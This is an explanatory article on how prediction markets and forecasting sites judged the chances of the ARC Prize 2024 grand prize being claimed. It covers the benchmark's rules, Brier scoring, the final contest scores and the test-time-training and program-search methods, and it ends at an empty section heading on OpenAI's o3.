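# Forecasts of whether the ARC Prize 2024 grand prize would be claimed

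## The benchmark, the prize rules and the forecasting sites

ARC Prize 2024 was a public artificial intelligence (AI) competition that ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered a grand prize to the first team whose program solved at least 85% of a hidden set of 100 grid puzzles. The puzzles came from a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The organisers called it ARC-AGI for the contest, after artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors.

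While the contest ran, people on the forecasting websites Manifold, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open put probabilities on whether anyone would win the grand prize, how soon, or how close the best team would come. Nobody won it. Judging the forecasts still takes some care, because "85% on ARC" can mean several things and only one of them qualified for the prize.

### The puzzles

A puzzle, or task, consists of a few pairs of small grids. In each pair the second grid follows from the first by a rule that nobody states. The solver works out the rule from these demonstration pairs and applies it to a new grid, the test input, to produce the missing output. Every cell holds one of ten values. People see them as colours and programs read them as the digits 0 to 9, which is why Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, describe the benchmark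 as closer to a programming test than a visual one. Here is an invented example, smaller than most real tasks:

```
           input      output

Pair 1     5 0 0      0 0 5
           5 0 0      0 0 5
           0 0 0      0 0 0

Pair 2     0 4 0      0 4 0
           4 0 0      0 0 4
           0 0 0      0 0 0

Test       7 7 0        ?
           0 0 2
           0 1 0
```

From pair 1 alone, the rule could be "move everything two cells to the right" or "flip the grid left to right". Pair 2 shows that it is the flip, because the 4 in the middle column stays where it is. Flipping the test grid gives the rows 0 7 7, 2 0 0 and 0 1 0. The contest allowed two attempts per task, so a program that found two possible rules could submit a grid for each. An attempt earned credit only if every cell was right.

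Each task has its own rule, based on concepts children learn early, such as counting and simple geometry. Chollet meant this to prevent a program from passing the test by memorizing solutions in advance.

### Four sets of puzzles

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400, easier | Everyone | Building and training programs |
| Public evaluation set | 400, harder | Everyone | Researchers' tests of their own systems |
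| Semi-private set | 100, harder | The organisers, and companies whose models they test on it | Checking scores of commercial models |
| Private set | 100, harder | The organisers | Scoring the contest |

The organisers meant the three harder sets to be equally hard, but found during the contest that they probably were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports results on two of them. The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved 39% of the public evaluation set and 17% of the semi-private set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% and 5%.

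ARC Prize offered several possible reasons. Language models train on text from GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the public puzzles and their solutions, so a model may have seen the answers. Researchers may also tune their programs to the puzzles they can look at, and the public puzzles may just be easier. Leaked answers cannot explain every drop, because the largest was for the 2020 winner, a hand-built search program with no language model. Chance also affects the scores. On 100 tasks, the score of a program that would solve half of all such puzzles in the long run has a standard error of five percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between two sets is very weak evidence of a real difference.

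Within a week of the launch, a public claim confused two of the sets. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstration pairs. His colleague Buck Shlegeris announced on X that the method had scored 51% on the "test set", against a previous best of 34%. Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) recounts that the 51% came from a sample of the public evaluation set and the 34% from the private one. When the organisers tested a version of Greenblatt's method, it scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. Some methods therefore perform about as well on one set as on another, but nobody can tell in advance which methods will.

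The private set also had weaknesses. When announcing the winners, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that the puzzles had not changed since 2019 and that teams had made about 10,000 submissions against them. A team that submits often enough learns from its scores which changes help, even without seeing a puzzle.

### What a team had to do to claim the grand prize

A winning team had to meet all of these conditions:

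- score at least 85% on the private set;
- submit the program through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, between 11 June and 10 November 2024;
- run it on a single P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia brought out in 2016, and finish in under 12 hours;
- run it without internet access;
- release the solution as open source.

Twelve hours for 100 tasks comes to about seven minutes per puzzle on an old chip. The internet ban excluded every commercial model that runs on its owner's servers, including GPT-4o and Claude, though teams could use models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 3. These rules drew the most complaints at launch. A day after opening the contest, ARC Prize (2024) replied that the ban reduced cheating and kept the puzzles from leaking. The limit on computing was based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns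 something new. A big enough computer could solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of candidate programs, which the organisers thought would prove nothing.

Greenblatt's score rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs per puzzle. He used about two thousand programs per puzzle to score 43%, and Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million. A laboratory with a large budget could therefore pass 85% with a system that could not run on the contest's one chip.

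The organisers set up a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that did not meet the contest rules. It allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing per entry. The organisers ranked systems on the public evaluation set and used the semi-private set as a check. The leaderboard had no prize in 2024.

The open-source rule also meant that a company could reach 85% on the private set and not win the prize if it didn't release its code. ARC Prize said at the start that if somebody beat the benchmark privately, the contest would continue until somebody else reproduced the work in the open. Forecasters had to allow for this only when the question was about the prize rather than a score.

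Sources give different figures for the grand prize. Mitchell gave it as $500,000 in the summer of 2024, as did Big Think (2024). By the second half of September, ARC Prize was advertising $600,000 on the contest's home page, and the organisers' later review of the year also lists $600,000 as unclaimed. The organisers probably raised the prize during the contest, but either way, a winner at the deadline would have received $600,000. The "$1 million" in the headlines was the whole pool, which included smaller awards for the best scores and papers.

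### Why 85%

The organisers chose the number partly by judgement and partly from thin evidence about human performance. They considered goals as high as 95 to 100%, and ARC Prize called the final choice "somewhat arbitrary". It was meant to be high enough to count the benchmark as solved but low enough to allow for flaws in the puzzles. The organisers also relied on the existing literature, which in practice meant a 2021 study from New York University. As Mitchell describes it, online workers tried forty tasks from the public training set, and on average about 84% of the workers got each task right.

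At launch the organisers presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. The study had in fact used only the easier training tasks, and Knoop corrected the mistake the next day. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2024), which opened on 14 June, still quoted the organisers' line that "Humans easily score 85% in ARC".

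Better data on human performance arrived during the contest. In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 online participants, who averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set. Two testers who took the private set scored 97% and 98%. The gap could be explained by the testers being more careful or more practised than the average online participant. Together, the results put the 85% threshold above what a typical crowd worker scores but comfortably within reach of a capable, motivated person.

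Programs scored far below what the grand prize required. The winner in 2020 solved about 20% of the private set (published figures run from 19% to 21%), and combining the top two entries gave 31%. The record then hardly moved until 2023, when a team called MindsAI reached 34%. The organisers give the record at the start of the 2024 contest as 33%. The best score had risen by about 13 percentage points in about four years, and a winner needed about 50 more in five months.

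ARC Prize found that 49 of the 100 private puzzles were solved by at least one team in 2020, with all the teams using some kind of brute-force search. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect quick gains up to around 50%, but reaching 85% meant solving at least 36 puzzles that no team had solved in 2020.

### How the three sites produce a probability

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana (Ṁ). Any user can open a market on any question, and the creator normally writes and applies the resolution criteria, the rules that determine how the market settles. Traders buy Yes or No shares, and a share on the correct side pays out one unit. In Manifold's example, a trader who sees a price of 50% and believes the true chance is 60% can pay 0.50 for a Yes share and expect to make 0.10 on it. Such purchases push the price up until nobody thinks Yes is underpriced,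 and the resulting price serves as the market's probability.

The other side of each trade can be a program, the automated market maker. In the design that Manifold documented in 2022, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two amounts constant. For a market that opens at 50%, this means keeping their product constant, and the probability is the number of No shares divided by the total. Take a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No, and a trader who stakes Ṁ20 on Yes:

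1. The program turns the Ṁ20 into 20 Yes and 20 No shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 120 of each.
2. It pays out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 83.3 Yes shares in the pool and gives the trader 36.7.
3. The new probability is 120 / (120 + 83.3), or 59%.

A Ṁ20 bet moved the market nine points. In a pool fifty times as large, the same bet would have moved it by about a fifth of a point. A Manifold price is therefore more trustworthy when many people have traded on it.

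Metaculus forecasters type in a probability rather than buying shares or staking anything. The site combines each person's latest forecast into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In Metaculus's own example, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, which makes the community prediction 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, it falls to 60%, the middle of the three. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. One person with an extreme view cannot move the median far. For questions about a date or a number, forecasters spread their probability over a range of answers, sometimes including "later than the last date shown". Metaculus staff settle questions by the written resolution criteria, even where the background text suggests something else.

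Good Judgment Open also pools the opinions of volunteers without any trading. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, a guide from a University of Maryland research laboratory, illustrates the general method with three people who put an event at 80%, 65% and 90%. Their average is about 78%, and it changes whenever one of them revises their forecast. Good Judgment Open's ARC question offered five bands for the winner's score, from "less than 40%" to "85% or higher", and the crowd forecast was a percentage for each band. The question drew 45 forecasters, fewer than a third of the site's average for older questions.

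The Brier score is the usual measure of the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. No team claimed the grand prize, so a forecast that gave a 20% chance of a team claiming it scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If a team had claimed it, the same forecast would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

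Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Some people add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles the score. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) does this for a 70% forecast of rain on a day when it rains, and gets 0.18 where the one-sided formula gives 0.09.

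## What the grand prize markets asked and what traders expected

Manifold traders thought the grand prize was very unlikely to be claimed in 2024, with two undated market probabilities of 4% and 6%. They thought a claim by the end of 2025 was about as likely as not, with the market at 49% in mid-December 2024, about a month after the contest had closed.

### The questions

The Manifold user Jacob Pfau opened a market for each deadline. The longer-running one, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, had 202 traders and about Ṁ370,000 in trades by mid-December 2024. Pfau linked it to a "2024 version", probably the market listed as *Will the ARC-AGI Grand Prize be claimed in 2024?*. That market could effectively resolve Yes only if someone submitted a winning entry by the contest's deadline of 10 November.

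In the longer market, Yes meant a score of at least 85% on the private set. Pfau added that this threshold would stay the same even if the organisers changed the requirements in 2025. A win in 2024 would also have counted. The terms did not address two possibilities. A team might reach 85% but refuse to publish its code, which would meet the written criterion without earning the prize named in the market's title. The organisers might also replace the puzzles. When Chollet and Knoop launched the contest on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet said he wanted to release a second version of the benchmark within the year. One trader in Pfau's market thought a switch to harder puzzles would be unfair to people who had put a lot of work into the old ones.

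Manifold user Yaqubali opened a much smaller market, *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, with 22 traders and about Ṁ1,000 in trades. The possible answers were 2025, 2027, 2030 and 2050, and only the earliest correct one paid out, so "2025" meant a claim in 2024 and "2027" meant a claim in 2025 or 2026. The labels confused at least one trader, who asked whether a win in the next month would make every answer correct. Traders put 7% on "2025", 51% on "2027", 40% on "2030" and 1.4% on "2050".

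Traders on another Manifold market, named after the Dwarkesh Podcast, bet on which of several scores the 2024 competition would reach. Like the Good Judgment Open question on the winner's score, this market could distinguish a near miss from a much lower score, which a yes-or-no market on the prize can't do. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose to 55.5% during the contest, so teams reached only the thresholds up to that level. Forecasters on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* predicted a date, with no deadline tied to the 2024 contest.

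ARC Prize lists the 2024 grand prize as unclaimed, so the correct answer to whether it would be claimed in 2024 was No, and the answer "2025" in Yaqubali's market was wrong. ARC Prize later reported that the grand prize went unclaimed again in 2025, although the contest used harder puzzles by then.

### What the prices imply

Manifold shows related markets and their current prices beside each question. Two undated lists from beside Yaqubali's market, the second from Manifold's other copy of the page, give these prices for a claim:

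| Deadline in the market's title | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 6% | 4% |
| By end of 2025 (Pfau) | 51% | 57% |
| Before January 2026 | 48% | 53% |
| By end of 2026 | 55% | 68% |
| Before 2027 | 69% | 78% |
| Before 2030 | 78% | 83% |

"By end of 2026" and "before 2027" are the same deadline, but the two markets' prices differ by 14 points in the first list and 10 in the second. If their terms were identical, a trader could have bought Yes in the cheaper market for 0.55 and No in the other for 0.31, spending 0.86 for a guaranteed payout of 1. Differences in the fine print may account for some of the gap, but more likely few people were trading and nobody bothered to correct the prices when only play money was at stake. The first two answers in Yaqubali's market add up to 58%, a third figure for the same deadline.

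Very low prices can also overstate the chance that traders see. Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* is apparently Yaqubali's market under new terms, which date from after March 2025. It still had 3% on a claim in "2023-2024", although everyone could know by then that nobody had won. (Manifold's other late copy, with the old labels, had 0.8%.) A trader who corrected such a price would gain very little and might wait until 2050 to collect. Some of the 4 to 7% on a 2024 claim may have been a similar uncorrected error, so the prices don't show that traders saw a 1-in-20 chance.

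The two deadlines in Pfau's markets also imply a forecast for 2025 alone. With 6% on a claim in 2024 and 51% on a claim by the end of 2025, the chance of a claim in 2025, given none in 2024, is (0.51 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or 48%. The second list gives 55%. Both are much higher than the 4% or 6% for 2024, but how surprising the gap is depends on when people traded. If a win was equally likely in every month that the prize remained open, a 50% chance over twelve months would correspond to about 25% over the five months of the 2024 contest and about 6% over one month. If the low prices come from the last weeks before the deadline, they fit the 2025 prices well. If they come from June, traders expected progress to speed up sharply after the first contest.

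The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, which drew 78 traders, tried to limit late trading by setting the market to close on 31 December 2024. When a trader took the date for a mistake, the creator replied that people should have to make their predictions a year ahead.

### Reasons to expect a claim

The plainest argument for Yes came from a trader in Pfau's longer market who forecast 85% accuracy when the best score was around 30%. The trader called the reasoning "vibes based for the most part", and argued that the puzzles looked easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and beating the benchmark would bring status. Someone in that market placed a standing order to buy Ṁ50,000 of Yes at any price up to 75%.

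The prize attracted effort, and ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to the benchmark by the end of the contest. But most of the money in AI was going into large commercial models, which the contest excluded. That investment was a better reason to expect some system to reach 85% eventually than to expect an open-source winner by November.

Patel made a more careful argument in the launch interview, partly as devil's advocate. Other benchmarks had looked hard, but models had soon scored well on them. Patel cited MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MATH, a set of competition problems, both of which had been meant as tests of general intelligence only a couple of years earlier. Patel's explanation was that a model may at first solve a given problem once in a thousand attempts, then once in a hundred, then once in ten. Its score stays low while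 it usually fails, then rises sharply as it starts to succeed reliably. On this view, a score of 35% on ARC could be the start of a rapid rise.

Jack Cole of the MindsAI team scored the 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Patel pointed out that the leading models were about a thousand times larger. Chollet answered that size had little to do with Cole's result. Cole first trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, then used test-time training, briefly retraining the model on each puzzle's examples before it answered. Chollet said the approach scored 1 or 2% without that last step.

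This exchange gave forecasters a reason to think the contest was winnable, even though Chollet was arguing the other side. The computing limit applied only while a program was solving the hidden puzzles, so teams could train as much as they liked beforehand. Chollet also conceded that somebody might generate hundreds of millions of practice puzzles, enough to overlap with the hidden ones, and score very highly without the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. A team that did this within the rules would still have won.

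In November, one trader bought Ṁ50 of Yes at 54% after quoting a paper on test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reported that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53% on the public evaluation set, and 61.9% when combined with a program-writing method. The result was good evidence that test-time training worked, since accuracy was up to six times as high as with ordinary training. It was weaker evidence that the prize would be claimed, because 61.9% was still 23 points below the prize threshold and anyone could look up the answers to the public set.

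### Reasons to doubt it

Knoop told Patel on launch day that he did not expect a winner that year, and he thought the benchmark would take years to solve. He based this on the saying "the longer it takes, the longer it takes", which he had picked up from a statistician at Zapier.

The saying can be turned into a rough forecast. A simple rule for things with no known lifespan puts the chance that something T months old ends within the next t months at t / (T + t). The benchmark had gone unbeaten for about 54 months when the contest opened, so the rule gives 5/59, or about 8%, for the five months of the contest and about a quarter for the period up to the end of 2025. The rule leaves out everything people knew about AI in 2024, including the new money and attention the prize would bring. Its estimate is close to the traders' price for 2024 but only half their price for 2025, so the traders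 must have thought the second year would be quite unlike the benchmark's past.

The organisers planned to run the contest every year until somebody reached 85%, pay smaller awards for progress, and use the winter break to share the best methods with the teams. Knoop also said they would raise the prize if the benchmark was still unbeaten after three months, which probably explains why the advertised sum grew during the contest.

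Chollet's doubts were about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He was "pretty skeptical" that one would score 80% within a year, but did not rule it out. He thought they mostly retrieve and reapply patterns from their training data. Patel suggested that models trained on images might do much better soon. Chollet replied that the grids were small enough to write out as text, and that LLMs handled slight variations on puzzles they had trained on well but struggled with unfamiliar ones.

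A few nights before the interview, Patel showed a puzzle to some machine-learning researchers who were sure an LLM could solve it. They gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it missed the pattern.

Manifold also had a market on Chollet's doubt, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?*, where 31 traders put the chance at 35%. The creator allowed the model to reason step by step in text but excluded systems that add a substantial search through possible solutions. The market stays open until somebody wins or the competition shuts down, so the 2024 result didn't settle it.

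The contest rules gave traders further reasons to bet on No. One trader in Pfau's market reminded the others that entrants couldn't use closed models to solve the puzzles, though they could use distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). The rules also barred the method that Greenblatt described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. Greenblatt treated the prize and the capabilities of closed models as separate questions, and opened a Manifold market on the second, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*.

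Forecasters could disagree about how much the hardware limit mattered. Patel estimated that the contest's P100 chip had about a tenth of the computing power of an H100, the chip then common in AI laboratories. Chollet thought seven minutes on a P100 was plenty for such simple puzzles. The secondary leaderboard offers some evidence for Chollet's view, because its scores stayed close to the contest's during 2024, according to ARC Prize, even though entrants had about a thousand times as much computing power. For most of the year, teams without the contest's restrictions did not reach 85% either.

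OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September, didn't change this. It scored about twice as high as GPT-4o and roughly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In late October, with about two weeks left, ARC Prize still said there was "a long way to go". A trader who had followed the scores had little reason to buy Yes even at 4%.

### Scoring the forecasts

Because the outcome was No, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016 and a 50% forecast has a score of 0.25. The first score is better by a factor of about 156, but that ratio greatly overstates how much evidence the outcome provides of a difference between the two forecasters.

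Suppose one person believed the chance that the prize would be claimed was 4%, another believed it was 50%, and an observer thought each was equally likely to be right. The prize went unclaimed, an outcome to which the first person had given a probability of 0.96 and the second 0.50. The observer should now be 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.50), or 66%, confident in the first person's number. That is a modest increase from 50%, even though the two forecasts were very far apart.

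The outcome shows almost nothing about which of two closer forecasts was better. If the other forecaster had said 20%, the same calculation would leave the observer only 55% confident in the 4%. Favouring the lower number by 20 to 1 would require 17 unrelated questions with the same pair of forecasts, all ending in No. Someone who answers 0% to every question about a difficult prize would have beaten all of the forecasters this time, with a perfect score of zero and no knowledge of AI. Pfau's 2024 market and Yaqubali's "2025" answer also don't count as two successes for Manifold's traders, because the same event decided both.

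## How the contest ended at 53.5%

A three-person team called the ARChitects won ARC Prize 2024 with a program that solved 53.5% of the private set, well short of the 85% required for the grand prize. MindsAI scored 55.5% but won nothing because it did not publish its code. That decision did not affect the grand prize, but it reversed the outcome of the Good Judgment Open question on the winner's score.

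### The scores from June to November

MindsAI, which already held the record when the contest opened, led on each of these dates:

- On 11 June the record was 33%.
- Eleven days later, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) announced 39%.
- In mid-July the team passed 40% for the first time, with the 41% in ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*.
- On 22 July Jack Cole of MindsAI posted a score of 43%, which ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 4* (2024) passed on to its readers.
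- In August the team was still at 43%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024).
- On 30 August ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) reported a rise of 13 points since the start, which puts the record at about 46%.
- At the deadline on 10 November it was 55.5%.

The record rose by 10 points in the first six weeks and by 12.5 in the remaining sixteen. At the end of August, a team needed 39 more points in 72 days, more than three times the pace of the contest so far. Patel had suggested at launch that a score around 35% might be the start of a sharp rise, but gains slowed over the five months.

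The final scores, which ARC Prize (2024) published on 6 December, were:

| Team | Score on the private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None (code not published) |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI scored two points more than the ARChitects, a difference of two puzzles, which is too small to show that MindsAI had the better program. The ARChitects' 13.5-point lead over Barbadillo is less likely to be luck. Most of the 1,430 teams never came close to the leaders. In mid-July only six had beaten the free public template programs, and at the end of August only four were above 30%.

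### Test-time training

The ARChitects began with an openly available language model of 8 billion parameters, over thirty times the size of the one MindsAI had used before the contest. Their program predicted the output grid directly, without first writing down a rule. It worked roughly like this:

1. **Training in advance.** The team trained the model on known puzzles and on altered copies of them. If you rotate every grid in a puzzle, or swap two colours throughout, you get a different puzzle that still has a correct answer. There are eight ways to turn or reflect a grid and about 3.6 million ways to reassign ten colours, so a single puzzle can yield up to 29 million variants.
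2. **Training on the hidden puzzle.** The demonstration pairs come with their answers, so the program can use them as practice questions. It adjusts the model to predict a demonstration output from its input and the other pairs. Three or four pairs are very little to learn from, and altered copies provide more.
3. **Generating candidate answers.** The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible value. If it always takes the likeliest value, it produces only one grid, and a single wrong cell ruins it. The program instead searches depth-first: it follows one sequence of values until the sequence becomes too improbable, then goes back and tries another. This produces several plausible grids.
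4. **Choosing between them.** The program rotates or recolours the puzzle together with each candidate answer, then checks how probable the model finds that answer in each version. It submits the candidates that hold up best.

The last step works because a correct answer should stay correct however the puzzle is turned. Suppose the model gives one candidate answer a probability of 0.4 in each of three versions of the puzzle, and gives another 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01. The second answer has the higher average, but multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.064 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The second answer's probability was high in only some versions, which suggests that the model had not found the rule.

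The team later refined the method. In May 2025, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reported a score of 71.6% on the public evaluation set, at an average cost of about two cents per puzzle, which was low enough for the contest's computing limit. Even after six more months of work, and on puzzles that anyone could study, the method scored 13 points below the grand prize threshold.

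### Program search

Greenblatt's GPT-4o method looks for a rule in the form of computer code. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the original run, which used about 8,000 programs per puzzle:

1. Greenblatt showed GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and as text. The text listed the connected shapes in each grid and, where the grids were the same size, the cells that changed. A few handwritten examples showed how to reason through a puzzle.
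2. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs, each a guess at the rule.
3. A computer ran the programs on the demonstration pairs. Greenblatt took the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had produced and what it should have produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs.
4. The programs that reproduced every demonstration pair then voted on the answer to the test input.

The repairs raised the method's score from 37% to 50% on a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles. Greenblatt estimated that sampling from the best prompt alone would have required 100,000 programs per puzzle to get the same improvement. The 43% on the semi-private set came from a smaller run, with about 2,000 programs per puzzle.

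Knoop and Chollet estimated that this approach would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the benchmark, which agrees with *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. Greenblatt gained about three percentage points each time the number of programs doubled, and calculated that 70% would take about two million. Reaching 85% at that rate would take another five doublings, for a total of 67 million programs. If the repairs keep fixing a fifth of the remaining failures, each doubling adds less and the total comes to about 160 million. Greenblatt called that assumption dubious, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold so far beyond the data.

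The estimate also applies only to one method and one model. Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with at most 500 programs per puzzle. Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeated the repair step many times. The program kept the candidates that did best on the demonstration pairs, asked for variations on them, and tested those. It also kept some weaker but different candidates so that the search would not get stuck on one idea. On Greenblatt's trend, a rise from 43% to 53.6% would have taken over 20,000 programs, but better search and a different model reached that score with a quarter of the original 2,000.

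### Combining the two

Writing a program and predicting the grid directly tend to solve different puzzles. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a study by Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and others that found this even when both methods used the same training data and type of model. Programs work better for rules that involve exact counting or several operations in a row. Direct prediction works better for rules that are easy to see but hard to define, such as completing a damaged pattern.

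The difference matters because a team can combine the two methods. If each solved half the puzzles, together they would solve 75% if success with one was unrelated to success with the other, but only 50% if they solved the same half.

A computer can also check a program by running it on the demonstration pairs. A combined system can use a program's answer when one passes that check and use direct prediction when none does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reports a rise from 53% to 61.9% from this kind of combination.

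The gain was smaller on unpublished puzzles. Researchers from MIT and Cornell submitted a joint system to ARC-AGI-Pub that scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set but 47.5% on the semi-private set. Berman scored higher on the semi-private set using program search alone. The ARChitects won the contest without program search.

### Why nobody reached 85%

The contest's computing limit ruled out brute force, because testing 100 million candidate programs in seven minutes per puzzle would have meant writing and running more than 230,000 a second. The ban on internet access also ruled out Greenblatt's and Berman's methods.

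When the contest ended, the best score on ARC-AGI-Pub, which had looser rules, was Berman's 53.6%. In June, Greenblatt had given only a 35% chance that three top engineers could get GPT-4o to 85% on the public evaluation set for under $100 per puzzle, even with a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to retrain the model.

The entries did much better as a group. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet remarked that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries, combining many programs, could score 81% on the private set. He did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers. If 81% counts every puzzle that at least one entry solved, it overstates what a contestant could have scored, because a contestant has only two attempts and must choose which programs' answers to submit. Running many entries would also have exceeded the time limit.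 In 2020, the same kind of pooling gave 49%, when the best single team had about 20%.

The pooled entries scored 81%, so techniques for most of the puzzles already existed by late 2024, but in separate programs. A large part of the remaining problem was combining them into one efficient system. Even the pooled score, however, was four points short of the threshold.

When ARC Prize announced the winners, it called the failure to beat the benchmark "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". This is a fair conclusion about programs that meet the contest rules. A hidden winner is unlikely because teams could submit a program and see its score without publishing the code, as MindsAI did. But the evidence is weaker than the number of teams suggests, since so few of them improved on the free templates. The contest also lasted only five months, and the record was still rising. At its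 average pace over the contest, the record would have taken another six or seven months to reach 85%.

The contest was much weaker evidence about AI in general because its rules excluded the largest commercial models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's o3-preview passed 85% on the semi-private set.

### The Good Judgment Open question

Good Judgment Open asked what accuracy "the first prize winner" would achieve, and stopped taking forecasts when the contest closed. These were the final crowd forecasts:

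| Range for the winner's score | Probability from the crowd |
|---|---|
| Under 40% | 0% |
| From 40% to just under 55% | 2% |
| From 55% to just under 70% | 94% |
| From 70% to just under 85% | 3% |
| 85% or higher | 1% |

MindsAI's 55.5% was just inside the range that the crowd favoured, but the highest score did not guarantee first prize. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), published the day after the deadline, teams had to release their code by 24 November to qualify for a prize or a place on the leaderboard. MindsAI did not release its code, so the ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. The question therefore resolved to the 40–55% range, to which the crowd had given a 2% probability.

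Forecasters could not have known whether MindsAI would share its code, but they could have allowed for the possibility that it would not. Because the runner-up was below 55%, a score in the 40–55% range was at least as likely as MindsAI keeping its code private or failing the organisers' checks. A 2% chance was much too low, given that MindsAI was a startup whose method might be worth far more than the $25,000 first prize. ARC Prize later acknowledged that its open-source incentive did not quite suit such teams. MindsAI did take part on open-source terms the following year and came third. According to ARC Prize, all the winning entries that year were open source.

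The size of the crowd's error depends on the scoring rule. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software package, gives the plain Brier score for several categories. It adds up the squared error for every answer:

0² + (0.02 − 1)² + 0.94² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 1.85

The worst possible score is 2. The order of the ranges doesn't affect the score, so putting 94% on the range next to the correct one is penalized as much as putting it on "85% or higher".

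Another version gives credit for being close. The GitHub user swiftsam (2014), in *ordinal brier scoring*, published code that turns the ranges into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary, and averages the scores. For this forecast, the calculation is:

| Question | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Two-sided Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40%? | 0% | No | 0 |
| Below 55%? | 2% | Yes | 1.9208 |
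| Below 70%? | 96% | Yes | 0.0032 |
| Below 85%? | 99% | Yes | 0.0002 |

The average is 0.48. The crowd was almost perfect on three of the boundaries and almost as wrong as possible on the fourth.

Good Judgment Open most likely uses the ordered version for questions like this one. The site grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies, and swiftsam's code follows that tournament's scoring plan. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a later American tournament that also took the order of the answers into account.

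Under either rule, the crowd's final forecast did worse than an uninformed forecast of 20% on each range, which would have scored 0.80 on the plain version and 0.30 on the ordered one. These figures cover only the last forecast, but tournaments commonly average the scores for every day a question is open, and for much of the contest the record was below 55%.

The same forecast would have had a plain Brier score of 0.005 if MindsAI had released its code and passed the checks. The crowd had judged the state of the competition well but misjudged the eligibility rule. It also forecast the grand prize well, giving "85% or higher" a 1% probability, for a one-sided Brier score of 0.0001.

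For the 2025 contest, Good Judgment Open asked the same question about the winner's score but added a warning that a disqualified model's score would not count.

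## What OpenAI's o3 result settled and what it did not

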